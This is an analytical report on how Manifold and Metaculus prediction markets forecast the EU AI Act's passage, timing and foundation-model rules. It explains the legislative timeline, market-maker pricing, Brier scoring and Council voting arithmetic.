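# Manifold markets on the passage and timing of the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

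## What had to happen for the AI Act to become law, and how does Manifold put a probability on it?

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future, and the betting on each question produces a probability. In 2023 and 2024, some of its users bet on whether the European Union would agree on the Artificial Intelligence Act, when the law would pass, and whether it would regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. To judge those bets, a reader needs a timeline of what the EU did and some understanding of what a Manifold price measures.

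The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its rules get stricter as the potential harm grows. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Makers of general-purpose AI models, usually called foundation models in 2023, must publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also meet requirements for testing and incident reporting.

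### From proposal to law

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must both approve the same text before an EU law of this kind can pass. Voters directly elect the members of Parliament (MEPs), while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft, and it published the AI Act's on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of that draft, notes that Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", so either body could have stopped the Act.

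Parliament and the Council each began by settling their own version. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the ministers' position to 6 December 2022. MEPs backed their negotiating text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, opened that evening. Further rounds followed in July, September and October, as the European Parliament (2023) recorded, and three days of talks in December produced a provisional deal, known as the political agreement. *European Parliament approves landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a briefing from the law firm HFW, dates the deal to 8 December, while the Council of the EU dates it to 9 December. A market with a deadline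 of 8 December would have needed a rule for which date to use.

The deal settled the main points but had no legal force. The steps after a trilogue are normally routine because the hard bargaining is over, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' analysis *Why EU lawmakers won’t allow the AI Act to fall* explained in the weeks before the next vote. In this case, a dispute over the foundation-model rules made that vote uncertain. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, approved the final text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Briganti (2024), reporting for the Italian news agency ANSA, wrote that the outcome had been "by no means a foregone conclusion".

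Two parliamentary committees approved the text on 13 February, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The full Parliament followed on 13 March, voting 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU's lawyers and translators had not finished checking that version. Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) reports that a corrected version came back on 24 April and nobody objected.

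The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024) records that ministers adopted the Act on 21 May at a meeting on transport, telecommunications and energy. Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported that the vote was unanimous, though its headline wrongly names the European Council, which is the separate gathering of heads of state and government. According to European Sources Online, the Act was signed on 13 June and published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July. It entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, as set out in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from the German workplace-safety body KAN.

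| Date | Step | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | none | European Parliament |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | not given | Council of the EU |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position; trilogue opens | 499–28–93 | IAPP |
| 8 December 2023 (9 December in the Council's dating) | Political agreement | none | HFW, Council of the EU |
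| 2 February 2024 | Coreper approves the final text | unanimous | Briganti |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the Act | 523–46–49 | European Parliament |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | unanimous | Brussels Signal |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal publishes the Act | none | KAN |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | none | KAN |

At least four of these dates could count as the day the EU "passed" the AI Act: the December deal, the two formal adoption votes, and entry into force. The first and last are nearly eight months apart, so the wording of a question could determine which traders won.

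Most of the Act's rules did not apply as soon as it entered into force. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. A bet on the Act being "in effect" by some date could therefore refer to its entry into force or to the date when a particular set of rules began to apply.

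The exact dates were also hard to predict, and steps could come earlier or later than expected. After the Coreper vote, IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* gave 10 or 11 April as the expected date of the full Parliament's vote, but Parliament voted four weeks before then. The Future of Privacy Forum tentatively expected publication in May, but the Act was published in July. Both were informed observers forecasting at most a few months ahead, after the political question had been settled, and they were still off by one or two months.

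The election for a new European Parliament was fixed for June 2024, and the old Parliament would hold its last full session on 22–25 April. The Act did not legally have to pass by then, but new MEPs with different politics might have reopened the text instead of ratifying it, which Pinsent Masons gave as a reason to expect a compromise in time. If Parliament voted by late April, the remaining steps would probably follow within months. Missing that session could have caused a much longer delay, since the new Parliament would first have had to organise itself and might then have wanted changes. In January 2024, for example, a sensible forecast for passage by the end of the year depended mostly on the odds of making the April session. The deadline mattered less for the Council, whose membership does not turn over with a European election.

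### What a Manifold price is

Anyone with a Manifold account can write a question, and other users bet on it in mana (Ṁ), a play currency that they cannot convert into cash. In a yes/no market they buy YES or NO shares, each of which pays Ṁ1 if its side wins and nothing if it loses. If YES costs Ṁ0.75, traders who think the event is more than 75% likely expect to gain by buying YES, which raises its price, while those who think it is less likely buy NO, which lowers the price of YES. Manifold therefore tells users to read the price of YES as its probability.

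The person who writes a question on Manifold normally also decides its result. The site asks creators to set out resolution criteria in advance but lets them use their judgement, and moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. A creator may also resolve a market to a percentage instead of YES or NO. Only moderators and staff can now cancel a market, which returns everyone's mana, though creators could still do so in 2022. A trader in an AI Act market was therefore betting on both what the EU would do and how the market's creator would interpret it.

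The same FAQ says that the price will "converge to reflect the truth" as more people trade. This is a hope about heavily traded markets, and how well it applies to thinly traded ones depends on the mechanism that sets the price.

### How one bet moves the price

In a small market there may be nobody on the other side of a trade. Manifold solves this with an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of YES and NO shares and will always sell either. Call its stock of YES shares Y and its stock of NO shares N. In the simplest case the price of YES is

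N / (Y + N).

The formula gives a higher probability when more NO shares are left over, because a large stock of NO means that traders have been buying YES. Every mana a trader pays in becomes one new YES share and one new NO share. The pair is worth exactly Ṁ1 however the question resolves, so the program can always pay the winners.

The LessWrong post *Designing prediction markets* derives the number of shares a bet buys from one requirement, that each tiny fraction of a share should be bought at the current probability. If a trader spends a tiny sum dm on YES, N grows by dm. At a price of N / (Y + N), the trader receives dm × (Y + N) / N shares, so Y changes by dm minus that amount, which simplifies to −(Y / N) × dm. These changes keep the product Y × N constant, which is why the rule is called a constant-product market maker. The post acknowledges in a footnote that other price formulas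 would meet the same basic demands, so this rule is convenient but not the only option.

Take a market that opens with 100 shares of each kind and a trader who bets Ṁ50 on YES:

1. At the start the price is 100 / 200, or 50%, and the product is 100 × 100 = 10,000.
2. The Ṁ50 becomes 50 YES and 50 NO shares, and the pool now holds 150 of each.
3. To bring the product back to 10,000 with 150 NO shares, the pool must keep only 66.67 YES shares. The trader gets the other 83.33.
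4. The new price is 150 / 216.67, or about 69%.

The trader paid an average of Ṁ0.60 a share, between the old price and the new one. *prediction_market*, a third-party code library on Docs.rs that reproduces Manifold's rule, includes a test of the same case with the amounts doubled and the bet on NO instead of YES. In that test, a bet of 100 against a pool of 200 YES and 200 NO shares buys 166 shares, which is twice 83.33, rounded down.

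Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types* describes a slightly more general rule, which holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the two stocks, with weights that match the opening probability the creator picked. For a market that opens at 50%, the weights are equal, the mean is the square root of Y × N, and the rule reduces to the one above. At the time, the site also charged a fee of 10% of the bet times one minus the resulting probability. Here the fee is about Ṁ1.54, and the price still ends near 69%. Limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a stated price, can make a bigger difference. The site now fills a bet from these orders before using the automated pool.

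The example's 100-share pool is realistic. In 2022, creators paid Ṁ100 to open a market, and the whole fee became its liquidity, the shares available to trade against. A Ṁ200 bet in such a market moves the price from 50% to 90% if no limit orders are in the way. New accounts currently start with Ṁ1,000, so a newcomer could do that to five markets on the first day. With a pool ten times as deep, the Ṁ50 bet from the example would move the price only to about 52%.

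Other traders can profit by correcting a mistaken bet, but the profit may be small. Suppose the true chance is 50% and someone notices that the price is 69%. Buying NO until the price returns to 50% costs Ṁ33.33 and yields 83.33 NO shares, worth Ṁ41.67 on average. The expected profit is about Ṁ8 in play money, and it may take months to arrive, so many people will not bother. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* explains that past trades do not change the current depth of a yes/no market, although the site adds liquidity as more people join. A market with few traders therefore tends to have a shallow pool and few people watching it, and its price may reflect little more than the last bettor's opinion.

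### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for an uninformative forecast.

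Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses an older version that adds the squared gaps for both answers. The 70% forecast is also a 30% forecast of NO, and both are off by 0.3, so the total is 0.18. Its scores on yes/no questions are always double the ones above, so they need to be halved before the two are compared.

The date of the forecast matters even more than the formula. A forecaster might have given the Parliament vote a 60% chance in mid-January 2024, when several governments were still unhappy about the text, and 97% on 12 March, when the vote was on the next day's agenda. The first forecast scores 0.16 and the second 0.0009, only because the forecaster had read the news in between. For the same reason, prices just before a market resolves nearly always look very accurate, and a site whose only surviving price dates from the final week will appear more accurate than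 one whose surviving price is two months older.

A fair comparison therefore requires choosing the dates before looking at the prices, then using each forecaster's latest figure as of those dates. The useful dates are those when an outcome was still uncertain, such as the week before the December 2023 deal or late January 2024, before the Coreper vote. The forecasts also have to answer the same question, because "by the end of 2023" and "by the end of 2024" should have different probabilities on the same day.

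Even with fixed dates, the evidence comes from a single law. Every step in the table happened, so the forecasters most confident of YES get the best Brier scores, whether their confidence came from insight or habit. Each step also depended on the one before it, so ten markets on the Act's passage amount to far fewer than ten independent tests of the people betting in them.

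## What did Manifold's markets ask about the Act, and how did they score?

The most useful Manifold markets would be those on whether the EU would agree or pass the Act by the end of 2023, adopt it before the June 2024 elections, or have it in force before 2025. Searches for the first and third found no readable page, and the second has not been searched for. Such markets may well have existed, but this report has neither their wording nor their prices on the key dates, such as early November 2023, the days around the December deal, the eve of the Coreper vote or 12 March 2024. It therefore cannot give Brier scores for the main markets.

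*AI #38*, a newsletter published on LessWrong in November 2023, discusses the Act at length but gives no Manifold price. A dispute over foundation models was holding up the talks at the time, and the newsletter cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi for the view that without a compromise "the whole act likely dies". A price from that month would have been a real test of the market, because people following the talks closely thought the Act could fail, and negotiators reached a deal within weeks.

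A handful of small markets on side questions remain. Their main problem is ambiguous wording, which the missing markets would probably have had too.

### When did the Act "pass"?

The table below compares three natural deadlines with five possible meanings of "passed". The last row uses 2 August 2026, when most of the Act's provisions were due to start applying, according to White & Case's *EU AI Act enforcement timeline* (2024).

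| Meaning of "passed" | Date | By end of 2023 | By end of June 2024 | By end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | YES | YES | YES |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | NO | YES | YES |
| Council adoption | 21 May 2024 | NO | YES | YES |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | NO | NO | YES |
| General application | 2 August 2026 | NO | NO | NO |

A market on the Act being "passed by the end of 2023" resolves YES only if a political agreement counts as passing, which is a generous reading. According to *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the negotiators had agreed only on principles for the last disputed topics and left drafting the full text for later. So the two sides had not yet agreed on a final text or voted on one.

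The event in the second row is easy to confuse with an earlier vote. Parliament voted on the Act in June 2023, but only to set its negotiating position. A market creator who saw a headline about that vote could have resolved a 2023 market YES by mistake.

The mid-2024 deadline leaves more margin, since the Council adopted the Act almost six weeks before it. Sources differed on which vote counted. Meyer (2024), in *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*, reported in Fortune on 13 March that the law needed only rubber-stamping by the member states, whereas the forecasting site Metaculus dated the resolution of its question, *Passing of the AI Act* (2021), to the Council's vote on 21 May. The two dates are ten weeks apart but give the same answer for every deadline in the table, though they would give different answers for a deadline at the end of April.

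This kind of ambiguity can affect a market's price and score more than the event itself does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a market on "passed by the end of 2023" stood at 80% on 10 December, two days after the deal. Its Brier score would be 0.04 if the creator counted the deal as passage and 0.64 if the creator required a vote. Parliament had almost no chance of holding its final vote before New Year because the text was unfinished, so nearly all of that 80% would have been a guess about how the creator would resolve the question.

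Before the deal, a trader who gave it a 70% chance, and gave the creator a 60% chance of counting it, should have valued YES at the product of the two, about 42%. Someone who later took that price as a forecast of the deal would score it at 0.34, although the trader's own forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09. A price quoted in an old forum post would therefore be of limited use without the resolution criteria.

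### The side markets

Three small markets covered related questions. The last two columns of the table show the Brier score the displayed price would receive under each outcome. Only the agency market has both a price and a known resolution. The surviving material does not give the creator or opening date of any of the three.

| Question | Traders | Volume | Displayed price | Resolution | Score if YES | Score if NO |
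|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU announce a new agency for the Act before 2025? | 5 | Ṁ75 | 32% | YES | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Will all member states have implemented the Act by the end of 2024? | not shown | not shown | 20% | not shown | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Will a US state announce a similar law "by June 2024"? | 15 | Ṁ2,151 | 8% | not shown | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The first market, Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency to oversee…*, had a total volume of less than a tenth of the mana that a new account starts with, and its most successful trader made Ṁ12. The 32% comes from a copy stored on 21 September 2024. If the market opened at 50% with a 100-share pool, like the one in the earlier example, a single Ṁ46 bet on NO would have moved it to 32%. A later copy from Manifold shows that it resolved YES on 6 January, presumably in 2025, since the question ran to the end of 2024.

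A score of 0.46 is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But it is doubtful whether the market should have resolved YES.

The EU did create something new to oversee the Act, the AI Office. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, the Office dates from February 2024, is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Kroet (2024) called it a new unit within the Commission in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, a Euronews report from May of that year. The Commission now lists more than 125 staff in six units for the Office.

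In everyday English, that could easily be an agency. In EU usage, however, an agency is normally a separate body with its own legal personality. The AI Office has dedicated staff but is not such a body. The market's background text leaned towards the EU usage, quoting a think tank, The Future Society, that preferred an agency "with dedicated staff and legal personhood" to a board. On that reading, the market should have resolved NO, and the same 32% would score a respectable 0.10.

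The strict reading seems better, but the creator never defined "agency", and no explanation for the YES appears on the page. A trader had commented that the proposal, as it then stood, left enforcement to the member states, and asked how the market would resolve if one of them set up the agency. Nobody replied. It is unclear who made the final decision, because a later copy of the page includes the line "This question is managed and resolved by Manifold".

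The 32% price is also odd for September 2024, because the AI Office had by then existed for seven months. If traders had kept the price up to date, it was mostly their estimate of whether the Office would count, and had little to do with what the EU might do next. Otherwise it was an old price that nobody had corrected. With five traders, either is plausible.

Stored copies of Manifold's pages can also be older than they look. One copy of the agency market, which Manifold was apparently still serving in February 2026, shows the question open at 32%, although a copy from October 2025 shows it resolved. The February copy also shows an 8% chance that the US Congress would pass a major AI bill by 10 January 2025, a date that was by then more than a year in the past. Its contents probably date from around the end of 2024.

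The September 2024 copy is more believable. Several prices listed beside the agency question changed between that copy and the later one. For example, the chance that an anti-AI attack or protest would target a leading European AI organisation fell from 36% to 11%. The agency question stayed at 32%, most likely because nobody traded on it.

#### "Implemented in all member states"

The second question survives only in lists of related questions on other markets' pages, which showed it at 20% in both September and December 2024. Its criteria and resolution are unknown, so it has no score.

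Its wording would suit a directive, a type of EU law that each country has to transpose, or write into its own national law. The AI Act is a regulation, which does not need transposing. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* explains that the Act entered into force directly in every member state at once.

If "implemented" meant "in force", the answer had been YES since 1 August 2024, and a 20% price in September was badly wrong. If it meant "transposed", the event could never happen. The creator might also have meant the practical work governments still had to do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*, each country should name at least one notifying authority, which deals with the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which polices systems on the market. Simmons & Simmons give 2 August 2025 as the deadline for naming the surveillance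 authorities. To finish by the end of 2024, all 27 countries would have had to be seven months early.

A 20% chance looks high for that and far too low for entry into force. It would be a reasonable estimate from someone who didn't know which of these the creator meant.

#### A similar law in a US state

Manifold's *Will any US state announce a similar version of the EU AI…* had almost 30 times the volume of the agency market. Its creator described the Act as "currently under negotiation", so probably wrote the description before the December 2023 deal. A copy from 16 December 2024, more than five months after trading was due to close, shows a price of 8% and no resolution. The question still appears at 8% in an April 2025 copy of another market, *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act Codes of…*, and in a February 2026 copy of its own page, though either or both of these later copies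 may show outdated information. The market may never have been resolved.

One trader noticed that the market's closing date, 30 June, did not match its title, writing that "by June" typically means before 1 June on Manifold. No reply appears, so the deadline was uncertain by a month.

The obvious candidate for YES is Colorado's AI law of May 2024. It came before either deadline, so the dispute about June doesn't affect it, and the question is whether the law was "similar". The market's description emphasises that the EU Act sorts AI systems by risk and has stricter rules for the high-risk ones. Colorado's law also concentrates on high-risk systems, but it is much narrower. It deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it has no equivalent of the EU's list of bans or its rules for general-purpose models.

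The title also required only that a state "announce" such a law, which is a lower bar than enacting one. There is therefore a decent case for YES, which would give an 8% forecast a very poor score of 0.85. If "similar" meant close to the EU Act's full breadth, the market would resolve NO and the same forecast would score 0.01. The 8% is not evidence of what traders thought of Colorado's law, because the date of the last trade is missing and the forecast may predate the law.

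The market on the third draft concerned the code of practice, a document meant to help makers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Traders could bet on a series of date ranges. In the copy, which dates from April, the earliest range, before 15 March 2025, stood at 99%. A comment on the market reports that the draft had come out on 11 March, so scoring that 99% as a forecast would credit traders for an outcome that was already public. The question was better designed than the other three because a document's publication date leaves much less to argue about.

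### When the duties would apply

None of these markets covered when the Act's high-risk duties would start to apply to companies. In 2024 that seemed easy to answer, because the law contained the dates. In White & Case's timeline, most high-risk rules applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. Some systems already used by public authorities had until August 2030 to comply.

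The EU then changed the dates. The newsletter AI Central reported that negotiators agreed on amendments at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the first high-risk deadline. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The deal had nearly collapsed a week earlier over the treatment of industrial AI. German chancellor Friedrich Merz lobbied to exempt regulated product sectors from the Act altogether and won French and Italian backing before the talks resumed.

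The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. Many duties outside the high-risk category kept their August 2026 date. Belgium's telecoms regulator, BIPT, revised its public guide, *Application of the AI Act*, to match, changing the date when the Act would apply in full from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

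Suppose a market on whether the Act's main high-risk duties would apply by the end of 2026 had opened on 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force. A price of 95% would have looked cautious, since the Official Journal had already published the date. That market would now be about to resolve NO, giving the 95% forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Traders who had correctly predicted every vote on the Act would have had little advantage, because the outcome depended on a second law that the EU began negotiating more than a year later.

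## Did forecasters foresee that foundation models would stay in the Act?

The dispute over foundation models brought the AI Act close to failure in late 2023, so it is a good test of people forecasting the Act. Only one public forecast of whether the rules on foundation models would stay in survives, on Metaculus. It ended at 99%, and the rules did stay in. But the question was open mostly after negotiators had agreed on the rules, so the 99% is little guide to what forecasters believed in November 2023, when the EU's three most populous countries wanted the rules out.

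### How the rules got into the text

The Commission's 2021 draft contained nothing on foundation models. It sorted AI by use, so it set duties for a tool that screened job applicants but not for the language model underneath it. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how this changed under successive six-month presidencies of the Council. Slovenia added an article confirming that general-purpose AI fell outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. France, which would later lead the opposition, then proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk duties.

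Parliament went further in June 2023 with its Article 28b, which introduced the term "foundation model" and gave developers of these models duties regardless of how the models were eventually used. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs steering the Act through Parliament, explained that such models had become important only after the Commission wrote its draft. Euronews (2023) quoted him on 20 October as saying he saw no scenario in which the rules would disappear.

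At first the talks bore him out. In the trilogue on 24 October, negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, most of which came from outside Europe. Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November that would require all developers to document their models' performance and limits and show that they respected copyright. Makers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council still wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while Parliament wanted a definition in the law itself.

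### The November revolt

Days later, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models at a technical meeting of the Council, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven date the meeting to 9 November. In an interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said the walkout was on a Friday, which would be the 10th.

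Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Developers would have to publish information about safety tests. The plan included no penalties for withholding it, although some could be added later, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*.

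One argument against regulating foundation models directly drew on the Act's original principle that risk depends on use. The same model can write birthday poems and rank job applicants, but only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. On this view, duties on the model itself burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

The other part was about industry. The French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha feared that the rules would hold them back against American rivals with more money, data and computing power. Both had influential supporters. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that SAP and Bosch had funded Aleph Alpha, and that Mistral's lobbyist was its cofounder Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital economy minister until 2022. The tiered approach partly met the industrial objection, since its heaviest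 duties would fall mostly on foreign companies. But a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would presumably want to build a top-tier model, and would then face those duties too.

Parliament told the three governments that it was unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI while smaller firms carried all the duties, according to Bertuzzi (2024), writing for Euractiv. A company that builds a hiring tool on GPT-4 can test the tool, but only OpenAI can inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the underlying model. A law that binds only the last company in the chain may therefore require things that company cannot do.

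Voss was more conciliatory in a post that Meyer quotes. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information sharing, and that Parliament was already asking for these. If he was right, the disagreement was mainly about whether the duties would be binding and what would happen to a company that ignored them.

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the two tiers, softened the duties and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Developers would write documents called model cards describing how their models worked. Models posing a systemic risk would face extra monitoring, with the risk judged at first by computing power. The text also provided for voluntary codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. Parliament wanted much more, but within two days the compromise had become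 the basis for the talks. This was probably the most useful news of the month for forecasters, because the text under negotiation still included duties for developers of these models in the law itself.

### What the December deal contained

Negotiators agreed provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early Thursday, 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Talks then stalled over police use of AI, and the overall deal came a day later. Forecasters could therefore have had most of the answer on foundation models before a deal on the whole Act was secure.

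The deal was closer to Parliament's position than to the joint paper. All makers of general-purpose models must document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them adversarially by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The deal kept codes of practice as a way to work out the details of these duties. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes the deal as a mixture of Parliament's substance and the Council's structure, with elements from the EU's recent laws on digital platforms.

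The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

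6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup>.

At the time of the deal, GPT-4 was probably above the threshold and few other models were. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

A developer can check before release whether a model meets a compute threshold, but training compute is a weak indicator of the model's effects. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) contrasts the threshold with the centre's own two-tier proposal, which relied on demonstrated market impact. The centre also criticised the Act for giving outside researchers no right of access to the models.

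The final text partly exempts open-source developers. Those who release a model freely, including its parameters, need not supply the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) welcomed the deal as a sign that the EU could still regulate technology, but criticised how it treated foundation models and open source.

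### How close the Act came to being blocked

France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the deal before the winter holiday, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. If enough governments had rejected it in the Council, the foundation-model rules would have failed along with the rest of the Act.

Under the voting rule described in the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a law passes if at least 15 of the 27 member states support it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents with more than 35% of the population can block a law only if they include at least four states. An abstention counts as a vote against.

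For 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2023) put Germany's share of the EU population at 18.72%, France's at 15.11% and Italy's at 13.25%, or 47.08% together. That was far more than a blocking minority required, but the rules also required four states, so the three could not form one alone, although GZERO Media cited Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, for the view that they could.

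| States voting against | Number | Share of population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 47.08% | No |
| France, Germany, Italy, Austria | 4 | 49.10% | Yes |
| France, Germany, Austria, Malta | 4 | 35.97% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 3 | 30.38% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 31.59% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Poland | 4 | 38.75% | Yes |

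Malta and Poland are in the table only to illustrate the arithmetic. Austria was a real candidate, because it had its own complaints about data protection. Politico reported, in an account reproduced in OODA Loop's *EU countries strike deal on landmark AI rulebook*, that France, Germany and Austria had all hinted they might oppose the text, while Italy kept quiet. France, Germany and Austria together had 35.85% of the population, so any fourth state would have been enough to block it.

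Germany mattered most because, without it, France, Italy and Austria would have needed Spain, Poland or several smaller countries to form a blocking minority, and Spain had brokered the deal. On 30 January the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Berlin would support the Act. Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence*, for Agence Europe, that Wissing's party, the liberal FDP, had dropped its objections. Wissing said he had won improvements for smaller companies. Bertuzzi adds that the other parties in the governing coalition had left Wissing isolated. A day later the digital-rights network EDRi, in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), described the French and German attempt at a blocking minority as apparently over.

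The attempt had other weaknesses. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January, told governments to accept or reject the text as it stood and resisted French efforts to delay the vote. Reopening the main articles would have risked the agreement with Parliament. Italy had no leading AI start-up to protect and, as that year's chair of the G7, did not want a public fight over AI. The French government was divided. According to Bertuzzi, the economy ministry opposed the deal, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police.

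France was the last holdout and gave its support on 2 February, the day of the Coreper vote, "subject to strict conditions" (Insurance Journal, 2024). It had obtained regular updates to the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The definition of a systemic-risk model stayed the same.

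The unanimous vote makes the Act look safer than it had been a week earlier. Once Germany had decided to support the Act, France had little to gain from voting no, and by voting yes it could claim that the others had listened to its concerns. Austria and Slovakia also voted yes and put their objections in written statements. A forecaster who gave the Act a 20% chance of failing at Coreper in late January may have been reasonable, even though no country voted against it.

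### What Metaculus forecast

The Metaculus question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened on 10 October 2023, a month before the revolt. It attracted 92 forecasters and resolved YES on 12 July 2024, the day the Act was published. The final forecast of 99% has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but that score is almost meaningless.

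The question was open for 276 days, 217 of them after the December deal. Metaculus also scores forecasts at a single moment, called the "spot scoring time". For this question it was 13 October, before the dispute broke out. The surviving copy of the page has no price history, resolution criteria or text of the 14 comments, so it is unknown whether the forecast fell in November, or by how much.

Three searches found no Manifold market on foundation models or on the Coreper vote.

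It would have been reasonable for forecasters to lower their probabilities somewhat in November, given the news. CSET (2023), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned on 16 November that the whole Act could be in jeopardy. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that binding rules for foundation models were unlikely to get a qualified majority in the Council. For that to be right, at least one more government had to join the three, which was plausible. Zenner, who worked on the Act inside Parliament, said that on the day of the walkout he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most.

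But Zenner was talking about finishing the Act before the June 2024 elections, and the Metaculus question was due to stay open until the end of 2025. If the December trilogue had failed, the next Parliament would have had about 18 months to finish the Act before the question closed. The question might also have resolved YES even if France, Germany and Italy had won, provided the missing criteria counted a mandatory code of conduct in the Act as regulation.

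Suppose a forecaster in late November gave the Act an 85% chance of becoming law by the end of 2025, and an 85% chance of including the foundation-model rules if it did. The chance of both would be 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Both happened, so this forecast would have a Brier score of 0.08, while someone who ignored the news and stayed at 95% would have scored 0.0025. The second forecaster looks much better in hindsight, but if the true chance was 72%, the first would average 0.20 over many such cases and the second 0.25.

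A fall followed by a recovery also doesn't show by itself that traders panicked. When a well-calibrated forecast is at 95%, there is up to an 18% chance that it will drop to 72% before the question resolves, and 72% of those drops will still end in YES. The 18% is the largest chance that keeps today's forecast equal to the probability-weighted average of its possible later values: 0.18 × 72% + 0.82 × 100% ≈ 95%.

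A forecast still below 50% in the last week of November would be harder to defend. By then the Commission's compromise had kept the duties in the text, Parliament had rejected the joint paper, and the three governments still needed one more state to block anything. A forecaster would have had to believe that Parliament would give way almost completely, or that the Act would probably fail and not be revived for two years.

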